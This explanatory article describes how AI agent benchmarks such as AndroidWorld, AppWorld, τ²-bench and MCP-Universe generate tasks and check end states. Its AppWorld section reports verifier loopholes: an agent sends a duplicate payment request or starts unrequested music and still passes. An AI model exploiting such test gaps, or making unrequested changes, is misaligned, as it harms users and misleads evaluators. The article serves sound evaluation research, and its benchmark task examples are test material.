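A test of whether an assistant has cleared Wednesday's calendar should inspect the calendar. The assistant's reply may be wrong, and comparing its taps with a recorded demonstration would fail some correct runs, because most apps offer several ways to reach the same result. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) provides 116 task templates for 20 apps on a simulated Android phone, with programs that mostly read the end state from the phone's files and databases. AppWorld, a benchmark from the same year, also checks the end state, using simulated versions of nine everyday apps that an agent operates by writing code.

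### One calendar task from seed to clean-up

One of AndroidWorld's templates is "In Simple Calendar Pro, delete all events scheduled for this {day_of_week}." Like the other templates that change something on the phone, it comes with code for four jobs:

```
generate_random_params()   choose values for the blanks
initialize_task(phone)     put the starting data on the phone
is_successful(phone)       inspect the phone after the run → score from 0 to 1
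teardown(phone)            remove what the task left behind
```

Suppose the generator draws Wednesday. AndroidWorld sets the phone's clock to 15 October 2023, 15:34 UTC, before every task, so "this Wednesday" is always 18 October. The setup code then writes events directly into the calendar app's database. Some fall on the chosen day, and others are "noise" events that the agent should leave alone. The result might look like this (the events are invented):

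| Event | Time | Should the agent delete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Budget review | Wednesday 18 October, 10:00 | yes |
| Call with Ana | Wednesday 18 October, 15:00 | yes |
| Budget review | Thursday 19 October, 10:00 | no |
| Team lunch | Wednesday 25 October, 12:00 | no |

The agent receives the request, a screenshot and a list of the buttons and text on the screen. It can tap, swipe and type, with a limit of 12 actions for this task. Rawles and colleagues generally set the limit at about twice the number of actions a person needs.

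When the agent stops, the checker searches the app's database for the two events on 18 October. If either is still there, the agent fails. The result is the same whether the agent opened the events one at a time or selected them together in a list.

The clean-up code then prevents leftover data from affecting the next task. For example, AndroidWorld's text-message task empties the message database before and after each run.

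### A check that works for every instance

WebArena's designers wrote each check for one set of values, so changing a value could break the check. AndroidWorld uses the same parameters for the request, the starting data and the check. The designer must still consider every value a parameter can take, which Rawles and colleagues say is much more work than drawing random values.

In the calendar task, the value "Saturday" can make the request ambiguous. 15 October 2023 was a Sunday, so "this Saturday" could mean the day before or six days later. A designer would need to exclude Saturday or put the date in the request.

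Other templates need a check that handles more than one kind of result. In a task for the note-taking app Markor, the agent edits a note, and the seed determines whether it must add text at the top or bottom or replace the contents. The checker must compute the expected text for each case. Another template requires a playlist lasting between 45 and 50 minutes. The checker must accept any playlist in that range, and the setup code must supply songs that make one possible.

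For questions such as "What events do I have {date}?", AndroidWorld computes the reference answer from events it added to the calendar for that question. It also adds random events, and each question has rules to exclude any that would change the answer. The published example excludes events that start on the date asked about. That rule would not exclude an event that started the evening before and ran past midnight, unless the generator avoids such events in some other way.

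During development, six volunteers with programming experience worked through the tasks and found more than 30 bugs, which the researchers fixed.

Thirteen of AndroidWorld's 116 templates have no blanks, so a new seed gives the agent essentially the same task again. These tasks only involve switching Wi-Fi or Bluetooth on or off or setting the screen's brightness. Rawles and colleagues describe the supply of instances as practically infinite, but that isn't true of these templates.

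### Reusing checks across apps

The checkers read the phone's data through the Android Debug Bridge, a standard developer tool that can access files, databases and settings. Unrelated apps tend to store data in the same few ways, so one check can work for many of them.

| Where the result is | Example task | What the checker looks for |
|---|---|---|
| File | Create a note or a drawing | A file with the right name and, if needed, the right text |
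| Database | Add an expense or delete a recipe | A row that should exist or should be gone |
| System setting | Turn on Wi-Fi | The current value of the setting |
| Screen | Set a timer without starting it | The right time on the display |
| Agent's reply | Count this week's runs | The expected number |

Reading the screen is a fallback for results that are hard to find in stored data. It is less durable, because an update to the app can change the layout without changing what the app does.

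Designers can also combine checks. In one task, the agent must create a note and send its contents in a text message. The score is the average of the file check and the message check, so an agent that only creates the note gets 0.5.

### The same request with different data

AppWorld's agents write code instead of working from a screen. The code can call any of the apps' 457 functions, such as one that sends a payment request. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) counts 244 task templates, which AppWorld calls *scenarios*, and reports that the original tasks take 7 to 649 calls, with a median of 27.

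Each scenario has a generator with three parts, as Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) explain in *AppWorld-UL*, a later benchmark built on the same apps:

- The setup code chooses a user, fills any blanks in the request and changes a copy of a shared database to suit the task.
- The evaluation code tests the differences between the initial state and the end state.
- The solution code completes the task, and its end state must pass all the tests.

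An AppWorld scenario can keep the same request and change only the data behind it. In one scenario, the user wants to collect money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a work dinner. Its three instances have different diners and amounts. The agent has to find out who came, who has paid and how much the others owe.

The procedure stays much the same, though. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows*, took records of an agent's successful runs in three families of AppWorld tasks and had another agent turn them into fixed workflows. The workflows solved every new instance tested, at about one ninety-eighth of the agent's cost per run. In one family, the workflow didn't need a language model at all. Three instances of a scenario are therefore much less informative than three unrelated tasks.

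AppWorld reports two scores partly for this reason. The task score is the share of instances that pass all their tests. To measure consistency, the scenario score counts a scenario only if the agent succeeds on all of its instances.

### When the agent changes something else

An agent that deletes all four events in the calendar example has carried out the request, since 18 October is now empty, but it has also deleted two events that the user wanted to keep. Rawles and colleagues summarize the check for this task as a test that the target events no longer exist. This agent would pass that test, so the checker must also confirm that the events on 19 and 25 October are still there and unchanged.

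AppWorld's tests are meant to cover both halves, confirming that all the expected changes happened and that no unexpected ones did. They don't always succeed. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, examined the dinner task, whose tests on the app's data work roughly like this:

```
tables             only the expected tables have changed
existing requests  none edited or deleted
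new requests       match each one, by receiver, to the share that person owes
```

In a made-up example, Ben, Chloe and Dev each owe $24. An agent sends each of them a request, then sends Dev a second one for the same $24. The tests group the new requests by receiver, with one entry each, so the duplicate doesn't show up and the agent passes. Abrich fixed this by adding a test that requires exactly one new request for each person who owes money.

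Abrich repeated the last change in correct runs of 48 tasks from 16 scenarios. The repeat altered the data again in five scenarios, and the tests missed it in two of them, the dinner task and one in which the agent adds songs to a queue. The tests did reject all 168 runs in which Abrich left out part of the work or entered a wrong value. The audit covered a small part of AppWorld and tried only one kind of unwanted change, so these figures don't show how common the problem is.

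In AppWorld's published runs from 2024, agents made this mistake without prompting, sending the same payment request twice in 29 runs, though all 29 failed for various reasons.

It isn't always obvious which extra changes should count as damage. One agent that Abrich tested added the right songs to the queue but also started playing music, and it passed even the stricter tests. Some users would be annoyed by the music and others might not care. A checker that rejected every difference would fail agents for harmless changes, such as a new timestamp, so the designer has to decide which parts of the data may change.

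### The robustness experiment

Rawles and colleagues used AndroidWorld's parameters to test how much an agent's success depends on which instance of a task it gets. They ran M3A, their own agent, with GPT-4 Turbo on all 116 templates under three seeds. It scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%.

The researchers call these variations significant, but chance alone could explain them, just as it could explain the spread in GSM-Symbolic's scores. If an agent had a 29% chance of success on each of 116 tasks, the best and worst of three runs would typically differ by about seven points, as they do here.

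In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers ran the agent 20 times on each of five templates under two conditions. In one condition, every attempt used the same seed and therefore the same instance, while in the other, each attempt used a new seed.

The agent failed every time at adding an expense and at editing a note when the seed stayed the same, but it sometimes succeeded at each task with new seeds. Both differences were statistically significant. The differences on the other three templates (deleting calendar events, deleting a file and counting sports activities) were not statistically significant.

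When adding an expense, the agent could select "Housing" or "Social", which were visible, but not "Food", because it never discovered that it could scroll the row of categories sideways. In the note task, replacing text is harder than adding a line at the top because the agent has to select and delete the old contents first.

Running one instance 20 times gives a good estimate of the agent's success on that instance but little information about its success across the template. Someone who tested only the "Food" instance would conclude that the agent can't enter expenses. For the same effort, running 20 different instances would give a better estimate of how often the agent succeeds across the template and might reveal which values cause the failures. Repeating an instance is still useful for measuring the agent's randomness, because results on some tasks varied even with the same seed.

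### Scores since 2024

The best agent in *AndroidWorld* completed 30.6% of the tasks, in a single run with one seed. Two software engineers, given one attempt at each task, completed 80.0%. Most of their failures came from misreading a request or small slips such as a wrong file extension, so a careful person could complete more than 80%.

By November 2026, agents had reached the maximum score. Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, report 100% for a system from the company Minitap that divides each task among five language-model agents. This is a pass@3 score, which counts a template as solved if at least one of three attempts, each with a different seed, succeeds. The average success rate was 98.0%, and the system solved 94.0% of the templates on all three attempts. These figures correspond to seven failures in 348 runs, with each failure on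 a different template.

Favreau and colleagues used AndroidWorld's official checkers without changes, but their setup differed from the original in several ways:

| | Original setup | Minitap's setup |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | Simulated Pixel 6 with Android 13 | Simulated phones in the cloud with Android 14, real Pixel 7 phones with Android 17, and AndroidWorld's standard simulator |
| Limit per task | 10 to 120 actions, depending on the task | 400 actions and 30 minutes |
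| Headline score | One attempt per template | Best of three attempts per template |

The higher limit matters most for an agent that works slowly or recovers from its mistakes. On the calendar task, it allows 400 actions instead of 12. The phones probably matter less, because Rawles and colleagues' agent scored 28.4% on a simulated Pixel 5 with Android 12, within the range of its other results.

The three test seeds were new, but Favreau and colleagues had improved the system using other instances of the same 116 templates. An earlier version averaged 83.2% over two seeds, so the changes seem to have added about 15 points. On a second benchmark not used during development, the final version beat the earlier one by 7.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 14.7. At least some of the improvement probably carries over to other tasks, but the AndroidWorld score doesn't measure how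 much.

On 9 November 2026, AndroidWorld's public leaderboard listed five systems at 100%. The developers reported these scores themselves, each from one attempt per task. An agent with a 98% chance of success on every task would get a perfect score in about one run in ten, so a perfect run doesn't prove that an agent never fails. Average scores on AndroidWorld can no longer separate the best systems, but its generator could still produce enough instances to find the rare failures.

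AppWorld's scores have also risen, but they leave more room for improvement. On an undated page, Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* lists eight agents from the public leaderboard, with pass rates from 18% for one using GPT-4 Turbo to 73% for one using Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B is a small model, yet it beat GPT-4.1, which scored 62%, so that agent's developers had probably trained the model on AppWorld tasks.

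The most recent figures on the original tasks come from Chen and colleagues, who in July 2026 reported a task score of 85.3% and a scenario score of 70.6%, apparently for an agent using GPT-5.5 on 34 scenarios. Those scores correspond to 87 of 102 tasks and 24 of 34 scenarios. If the agent's failures had been spread randomly across tasks, it would have completed all three tasks in only about 62% of the scenarios. Its failures were somewhat concentrated in particular scenarios, which suggests that some scenarios were hard for it whatever data they used.

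### Adding tasks to the same apps

Other researchers can write new tasks for AndroidWorld's apps and run and check them with the same software. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this to compare agents that tap the screen with agents that type commands through the Android Debug Bridge. End-state checks suit this comparison because a correct change passes however the agent made it. On AndroidWorld's own tasks, the best command-line agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, scored 71.8%, and the best screen-based agent in their tests scored 69.3%.

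Gu and colleagues then added 45 templates for requests that are awkward to do by tapping. Examples include deleting every file of one type, listing expenses above the user's average, and finding out whether anyone sent a text during yesterday's meetings. A language model drafted the templates, and three mobile phone users reviewed them. Using three seeds per template produced 135 instances.

Each template has a checker compatible with AndroidWorld, which examines the phone's end state, the agent's answer or both. The researchers also tested the new tasks in three ways:

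- They wrote a reference solution for each template and confirmed that it passed the checker.
- Three people rated how realistic each request was, and they agreed closely.
- A program compared the wording of each template with AndroidWorld's to make sure that none was a near-copy.

A reference solution that works on one instance doesn't guarantee that the others are solvable. DigiWorld, covered later, replays a recorded solution on every configuration to check that each one is solvable.

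Command-line agents scored 60.7 to 68.9% on the new tasks, and screen-based agents scored 22.2 to 33.3%. The researchers chose tasks that favor the command line, so the gap doesn't mean command-line agents are better in general. But the two kinds of agent score about the same on AndroidWorld, so its choice of templates had hidden a large difference between them.

Changing existing tasks can also be slow. For AppWorld-UL, Chen and colleagues altered AppWorld scenarios so that the agent has to ask the user something, such as which of two notes to attach to an email. Each alteration took about six hours to design, write and verify, even though the apps, the data and the original generator already existed. The best agent completed 48.6% of the 516 resulting tasks.

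### What a new app requires

Apps added to AndroidWorld must work without a login and keep their data on the phone. This rules out many popular apps, which store data on a company's servers. Rawles and colleagues mostly chose open-source apps with similar screens, such as Simple Calendar Pro in place of Google Calendar.

The designer then installs a fixed version of the app and finds out where it stores its records. The setup code must create realistic records and insert them in a form the app accepts. If the app uses an ordinary database or plain files, the designer can reuse existing checks for much of the remaining work. Otherwise, the designer has to write new checks or read results from the screen.

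Questions about an app's data are easier to add once this code exists. Each is a short structured entry that gives the wording, the possible values, the relevant records and a rule for computing the answer, such as a count or a sum. Rawles and colleagues had a language model draft some of these entries. The model left out fields, invented others and wrote vague questions, so people had to review every draft. Correcting a draft could still be faster than writing a task from scratch.

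Adding an app to AppWorld would take more work, because the designer would have to write the app itself. But the designer would then control all of its data and could include services that normally need an account, such as shopping and payments.

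## τ²-bench: customer-service tasks combined from small faults

A phone company's assistant can look up an account, but it can't turn off airplane mode on a customer's phone, so it has to explain how. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced telecom tasks in which an agent guides a simulated customer whose phone doesn't work. Its generator combines small faults into 2,285 tasks and confirms that each one has a solution. The customer is also a language model, so an agent can fail because of the customer's mistakes.

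### A phone with two faults

In one task, John Smith's phone shows "No Service" because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. Each fault comes with functions that create it, functions that repair it and assertions, which are conditions the end state must meet:

```
           airplane mode             SIM card
create     turn_airplane_mode_on     unseat_sim_card
repair     toggle_airplane_mode      reseat_sim_card
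assert     service status = "connected"
```

The functions that create the faults can change any of the data, but the repairs can use only tools that the agent or the customer has. The agent has a troubleshooting manual and 13 tools for the company's records. The customer has 30 tools for the simulated phone, half for checking it and half for changing it. The model playing the customer also gets a short script with John's name, number and complaint, and an instruction to show mild frustration if the first suggestion fails.

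In a published run, the agent finds the account of a customer, John, and asks whether airplane mode is on. It is, and John turns it off, but there is still no signal. The agent then suggests reseating the SIM card, which works. As in AndroidWorld, the checker uses the phone's data afterward, not the conversation.

### Combining the faults

Some faults can't occur together. For example, a phone can't be set to prefer both 2G and 3G. The generator puts such alternatives in one group and takes at most one fault from each group. Suppose there are three groups, with 2, 1 and 3 faults. Each group also has a "no fault" option, so there are 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 combinations. One of these has no faults, which leaves 23 tasks.

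| Faults in the task | Calculation | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 1 + 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2×1 + 2×3 + 1×3 | 11 |
| 3 | 2×1×3 | 6 |

A fourth group with a single fault would raise the total to 47 tasks. But the tasks overlap heavily. The second group's only fault appears in 12 of the 23 existing tasks, so a mistake in its functions would affect about half the benchmark.

The telecom domain has 15 groups. Combining all of them freely would give at least 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 tasks, but the generator handles three kinds of complaint separately: no service, faulty mobile data and failed picture messages (MMS). It also requires a mobile-data task to include at least one mobile-data fault, and an MMS task at least one MMS fault, according to *Banking Data And Task Explorer*, an independent guide to the benchmark's code. The result is 2,285 tasks.

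Barres and colleagues kept 114 of them, chosen to balance the complaints and the number of faults.

| Faults | No service | Mobile data | MMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 18 | 16 | 17 |
| 4–5 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| 6–7 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| 8–9 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The smaller set is also cheaper to run. With GPT-4.1 in both roles, a conversation cost about 14.5 cents, so attempting every task once would cost about $17 for the 114 tasks and $330 for all 2,285. Anyone reporting a score should say which set they used, because in the copy of the code examined in the guide, the file meant for the 114-task sample contained all 2,285.

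### Two automatic checks

The repairs serve as a reference solution. For each task, the generator creates the faults on a working phone, runs the repairs and checks two things:

- After all the repairs, every assertion must hold.
- The task must stay unsolved until all the repairs have run.

John's task passes both checks:

| Repairs made | Airplane mode | SIM card | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | on | loose | no |
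| airplane mode only | off | loose | no |
| SIM card only | on | seated | no |
| both | off | seated | yes |

The first check proves that the available tools can solve the task. The second rules out tasks that are already solved at the start and, depending on how the program runs it, tasks that need fewer repairs than the generator lists. Suppose a task also included a data-saving mode that had no effect on service, and the program made the repairs in the order airplane mode, data saver, SIM card. The phone would have no service until the last step, so the task would pass even though the second repair was unnecessary. Leaving out each repair in turn would reveal the unnecessary one.

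Some faults can't be repaired. If the SIM card is locked with a PIN, the agent should transfer the customer to a human, and the checker looks for that transfer. According to the guide, there are 32 such tasks.

The checks prove only that each task has a solution, though Barres and colleagues call the tasks provably correct. The checks don't show that the customer's script is clear, that the manual contains what the agent needs to know, or that the simulated customer will behave properly. The assertions may also miss unwanted changes, as some of AppWorld's tests did. For example, they may not detect a switch to a different data plan when the customer has ruled that out.

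Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, corrected faults in the telecom tasks and in the older airline and retail tasks in a later release, *τ³-Bench*. Outside audits prompted many of these corrections. Faults can be much more common in tasks written by hand. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* notes known faults in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 original airline tasks.

### The first results

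GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. GPT-4.1 did much better on the benchmark's retail (74%) and airline (56%) tasks, where the customer only talks. Each agent attempted every task four times, so Barres and colleagues could report pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed (pass@k requires only one success). As *k* increased, scores fell faster in telecom than in the airline domain, so agents were less consistent in telecom.

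To measure how much of the difficulty came from working through a customer, the researchers also let the agent control the phone itself. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 points higher this way, and o4-mini's was 25 points higher. Part of the gain may have come from a written summary that the agent also received when working alone, which described the problem and what would count as fixing it.

Scores fell as the number of faults rose. When guiding a customer, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini solved almost none of the tasks that required more than seven actions. They did better working alone, but the improvement shrank from 30 or 40 points on short tasks to less than 20 on long ones, so coordinating with the customer was not the only difficulty.

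However, the number of faults is partly confounded with the type of complaint. All ten tasks with eight or nine faults are about MMS, and agents did worse on MMS and mobile-data tasks than on loss-of-service tasks. Comparing only MMS tasks would give a cleaner estimate of the effect of the number of faults.

The generator also varies the customer's personality. Some customers are patient 41-year-old office administrators, some are anxious 64-year-old retired librarians who worry that rebooting the phone will delete their photos, and the rest have no description. Agents generally did better with the administrator than with the librarian, but customers without a description were about as hard as the librarian or harder. Each group has only about 38 tasks, and the tasks differ between groups, so small differences in results mean little. Running every task with all three kinds of customer would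 be a fairer comparison.

### When the simulated customer makes the mistake

Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 200 conversations for errors by the simulated customer. An error is critical if it makes the task impossible to complete.

| Domain | Conversations | Critical errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 47 (47%) |
| Retail | 50 | 6 (12%) | 20 (40%) |
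| Telecom | 50 | 3 (6%) | 8 (16%) |

In one retail conversation, the customer confirmed a change to an order and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could make the change. In others, the customer forgot to mention a requirement or invented a detail.

The researchers attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the phone's tools. When the agent asks about the signal, the customer can check the simulated phone instead of making up an answer. The difference in total errors is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in critical errors, three against six in 50 conversations, could be.

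In all eight telecom errors, the agent offered to transfer the customer to a human, and the customer accepted and ended the conversation before the agent could make the transfer. This error is critical only if the transfer was the right answer. An agent that repairs the phone never offers a transfer, so the error rate depends partly on the agent. That may help explain how later models scored above 94%, which would be the highest possible score if 6% of conversations were always impossible to complete.

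A simulated customer can also follow its script perfectly and still behave unlike a real one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, the 2024 predecessor of τ²-bench, which has no telecom domain. The simulated customers varied less in their behavior and were more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong.

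*Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested τ-bench's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Agents did worse with simulated customers than with these people on hard tasks, but better on moderately hard ones. Agents also had less success with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, a difference that tests with a single simulated customer can't reveal. In both studies customers only talk, so the results may not carry over fully to customers who also have a phone to check.

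### TASTE: starting from the tool calls

The telecom tasks soon became too easy. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* reports that GPT-5 scored 96.7%, about two months after the benchmark's release. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* listed two models at 99.1%, equivalent to 113 of the 114 tasks. Adding the unused combinations probably wouldn't make the benchmark much harder, because they contain the same faults.

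*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, May 2026) presents a way to make harder tasks in the same three domains. Designers usually think of a situation and then work out which tools it requires. TASTE first picks a sequence of tools, such as "look up customer, send payment request, resume line", and then has a language model write a situation that requires it. This is meant to cover combinations of tools that a human author might never think of.

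Most random sequences make no sense, so TASTE learns which ones are plausible. It generates a sequence one tool at a time, and a language model judges the result. The program counts how often each tool follows a given pair of tools in plausible and implausible sequences. Leaving out an exponent that changes during training, it chooses the next tool in proportion to this weight:

```
         times seen in plausible sequences + 0.1
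weight = -----------------------------------------
         times seen in implausible sequences + 0.1
```

In an invented example, an agent has just looked up and canceled a flight reservation. "Send a refund certificate" has followed those two steps nine times in plausible sequences and once in an implausible one, so its weight is 9.1/1.1, or about 8.3. "Change the flights" has followed them eight times, always in implausible sequences, so its weight is 0.1/8.1, or about 0.012. TASTE will almost always choose the certificate over the flight change. After 3,000 rounds of training on the airline domain, 86.7% of its sequences were plausible, compared with 6.7% when it picked tools at random.

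TASTE then generates 2,000 sequences for each domain, groups similar ones and keeps one from the middle of each group. A language model turns each sequence into a customer script and the database records it needs. Programs check the records and run the tool calls. An agent must then solve the task by talking to the simulated customer. As hints, the agent gets the required calls in shuffled order, with some details blanked out.

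This last check tests the script as well as the tools, unlike the telecom generator's checks, but it is less certain than a proof. Keren and colleagues tried it on older tasks known to be sound or faulty. From the rates they report, it seems to have rejected all eight faulty airline tasks but accepted two of the nine faulty retail ones. They stress that nearly all the tasks it accepted were sound, but so were nearly all the tasks in the trial. If half of the new tasks were faulty and the check missed the same share of them as in retail, about a fifth of the accepted tasks would be faulty. The researchers also read the 15 final tasks that no agent had solved and found them all valid.

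Finally, a language model makes each task harder without changing the required tool calls. In one telecom task, Ido Levy has lost service because of an unpaid $85 bill. In the easy version, he knows about the bill and is willing to pay it. In the harder version, he withholds his phone number until the agent asks and wrongly insists that he paid last week. In other tasks, the model adds misleading records, such as a suitable flight with no seats left.

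The resulting benchmark, τᶜ-bench, has 278 tasks and cost $725 to generate. The table shows the percentage of telecom tasks that agents solved in the corrected τ²-bench set and in τᶜ-bench. Two models played the customer.

| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash as customer: τ² | τᶜ | GPT-5.2 as customer: τ² | τᶜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90 | 55 | 94 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81 | 72 | – | – |
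| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 44 | 62 | 47 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 53 | 48 | 80 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 | 27 | 46 | 33 |
| Qwen 32B | 40 | 38 | 28 | 31 |

Nearly every score fell, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 overtook Gemini 3 Flash. On single attempts, Gemini 3 Flash's airline score fell from 82% to 56%. The paper's summary reports a larger fall for the model, from 82–94% to 28–61% across the three domains, but the 28% appears to be the share of airline tasks it solved in all three attempts, while the 82% is for single attempts.

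Keren and colleagues suggest that high scores on the old tasks often reflect saturation rather than robust ability. In the airline and retail domains, success rates were 36 to 55% lower on the hardened tasks than on the easy versions with the same tool calls. Much of the drop therefore comes from difficult customers and misleading records rather than new combinations of tools.

Scores also depend on which model plays the customer. On the old telecom tasks, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 53% with one customer model and 80% with a second, while Qwen 32B scored 12 points lower with the second. *Lost in Simulation* found differences of up to nine points on retail tasks. Scores on these benchmarks need to be reported with the names of both the customer model and the agent.

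### Building a new domain

Barres and colleagues built the telecom domain in five stages, and people had to work on most of them.

| Stage | Work done by a language model or program | Work done by people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Company records and agent's tools | Language model writes a specification, code, sample data and tests | Correct the code until it passes the tests |
| 2. Customer's phone and tools | Language model writes code, sample data and tests | Correct the code until it passes the tests |
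| 3. Tasks | Program combines the faults and runs the two checks | Define the faults, repairs, assertions and groups |
| 4. Agent's manual | Language model writes it from the tasks and their solutions | Review it in stage 5 |
| 5. Refinement | – | Revise the tools, manual and faults together |

The researchers acknowledge that new domains still rely heavily on human experts. Once a domain exists, adding a fault takes only a few functions and a place in a group, and the generator combines it with everything else. TASTE needs the tools, the data and the manual, but no list of faults, and it costs about $2.50 per new task.

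The telecom generator's code is public, so other people can add faults to it. Sierra's later banking domain is harder to extend because, according to the guide, the public code contains the finished banking tasks but not the program that made them. Agents in the banking domain must search 698 company documents, and the best model at its release solved only about a quarter of the tasks.

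## MCP-Universe: correct answers fetched at scoring time

Suppose a test task asks for the cheapest direct economy flight from Singapore to Beijing five days from now. A designer can't store the answer, because the travel date depends on the day of the test and the price may change within hours. Weather reports and counts of open issues (bug reports and requests that a software project hasn't closed) also go out of date. ToolQA and WebArena avoid the problem by freezing their data. *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses checkers that fetch the current answer when they score a response.

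MCP-Universe, released in August 2025, connects agents to real services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers a service's functions, such as searching a map or creating a file, as tools that any compatible agent can call.

### Handwritten tasks with live answers

MCP-Universe has 231 tasks on 11 servers, covering maps, GitHub, finance, 3D design, web browsing and web search. Luo and colleagues wrote every task by hand, without templates or a generator, so the benchmark automates ground truth but not task generation. A phrase like "five days from now" turns one task into a new instance each day, but the parameter depends on the current date, and a seed can't reproduce an earlier day's prices.

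The researchers replaced any task that models could easily complete without the servers or solve consistently within five tries. The remaining tasks are probably harder than typical requests, so low scores don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use.

The tasks share 84 checkers:

| Kind | Number | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 4 | Whether the response has the required structure |
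| Fixed answer | 32 | Facts that don't change, such as a past stock price |
| Live answer | 48 | Current facts, such as a flight price or the number of open issues |

Most tasks have more than one check, and an agent has to pass them all. Contamination can affect the fixed answers but not those fetched at scoring time, such as next week's flight prices.

### Checking a stop on a road trip

One task asks for a driving route from Merlion Park in Singapore to the Petronas Towers in Kuala Lumpur, with one stop. The stop must be the gas station or restaurant closest to the midpoint of the route, with a rating of at least 4.2. The agent has to report its name and its place ID, the code that Google Maps uses for that location. Luo and colleagues publish a checker for the type of a stop, which works like this:

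```
for each stop in the response:
    search Google Maps for the stop's name
    look for a result with the same place ID; if there is none, fail
    read the types that Google Maps lists for that place
    if no listed type contains a required type, fail
pass
```

Suppose the agent chooses a roadside restaurant. The checker searches for the restaurant's name, finds the result with the matching ID, confirms that its types include "restaurant" and passes the stop. Nobody had to list the acceptable restaurants in advance. If the place later becomes a hotel and Google Maps records the change, the same response will fail.

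This checker covers only one requirement, so other checkers have to test the rating and the distance from the midpoint. Another must count the stops, because the loop would not fail a response with no stops.

The code can also fail correct answers and pass wrong ones. It searches for places by name, and a search for "Shell" may return a page of gas stations that doesn't include the right one, so a correct stop would fail. Looking up the place ID directly would avoid this. The type check uses substring matching, so "parking" would pass where the task required a "park".

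### The 2025 results

GPT-5 completed 43.7% of the tasks, ranging by subject from 30% of GitHub tasks to 68% of finance tasks. Grok-4 completed 33.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 29.4%. The best model with downloadable weights, GLM-4.5, completed 24.7%. Much stronger models have since replaced all four.

GPT-5 passed 66% of the live checks and 62% of the fixed ones, so current facts weren't clearly harder to find than permanent ones. Some failures had more to do with formatting than with finding facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed only 51% of the format checks, and o3 sometimes copied the format instructions into its answer without doing the task.

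Humans validated MCP-Universe only at the design stage, when other team members reviewed each task and checker for feasibility, ambiguity and correctness. The researchers report no human score on the tasks and no review of the checkers' verdicts. Reviews of WebArena's verdicts found many errors that its designers had missed, so some of the failures recorded on MCP-Universe may also be wrong.

### A reference agent working at the same time

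Live checkers need separate code for each kind of answer. *LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has a reference agent find the answer instead. Each of its 101 tasks comes with an approved plan that lists the tools to call, their inputs and any code for processing the results. When a test begins, the reference agent follows the plan while the tested agent works from the request alone. An LLM judge then compares the two results on a scale from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as success.

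For example, one task asks for a file listing the five newest open issues in Kubernetes, a large software project. The plan has two steps:

1. Search the project's open issues, sorted by creation date, and take the first five.
2. Write their titles and links to a file.

OpenAI's o3 drafted the tasks and plans, and people corrected them. The plans alone took about 120 hours of expert work, or 71 minutes each, and the team tested every task in at least three runs. GPT-5 succeeded on 58.4% of the tasks overall and on 39.0% of the hardest group. o3 came second with 46.5%.

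To validate the judge, experts scored six models' work on 30 tasks. Their agreement with the judge on results was above 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the experts used the same instructions as the judge, so the study probably wouldn't reveal a plan that produced the wrong reference answer.

At least one published plan seems to do that. The task asks for the first five YouTube results for "AI-generated art tools", but the plan searches for "AI art generator tutorial". An agent that follows the request will probably find different videos and lose marks. The reference agent can also make mistakes. It runs on GPT-4.1, which solved only 35.6% of the tasks without the plans. Following a plan is much easier, but nobody checks the reference agent's output during a test.

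### Tasks made from recorded runs

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, automate the tasks as well as the ground truth. Their system, released in July 2026, works in five stages:

1. A language model reads a server's list of tools and proposes goals that a user might have.
2. An agent pursues each goal on the live server, and the system records every call and result.
3. Another model turns a successful run into a request and a list of required effects, such as calling a certain tool or obtaining a certain value.
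4. A program tests the recorded run against that list and rejects the task if any effect is missing.
5. The tested agent attempts the task in a replay, which answers its calls with the recorded results.

The third stage can turn the first agent's choices into requirements. In the worked example, the request is to compare the financial health and recent performance of Apple, Microsoft and Google, using "latest ticker information, most recent quarterly earnings, and one year of price history".

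| Required effect | Does the request ask for it? |
|---|---|
| Fetch current information on the three companies | yes |
| Fetch their quarterly earnings | yes |
| Fetch a year of prices, with either of two tools | yes |
| Fetch their yearly balance sheets | not explicitly |
| Fetch their yearly income statements | not explicitly |
| Include six terms in the final message, among them "fundamentals" and "balance sheet" | not explicitly |

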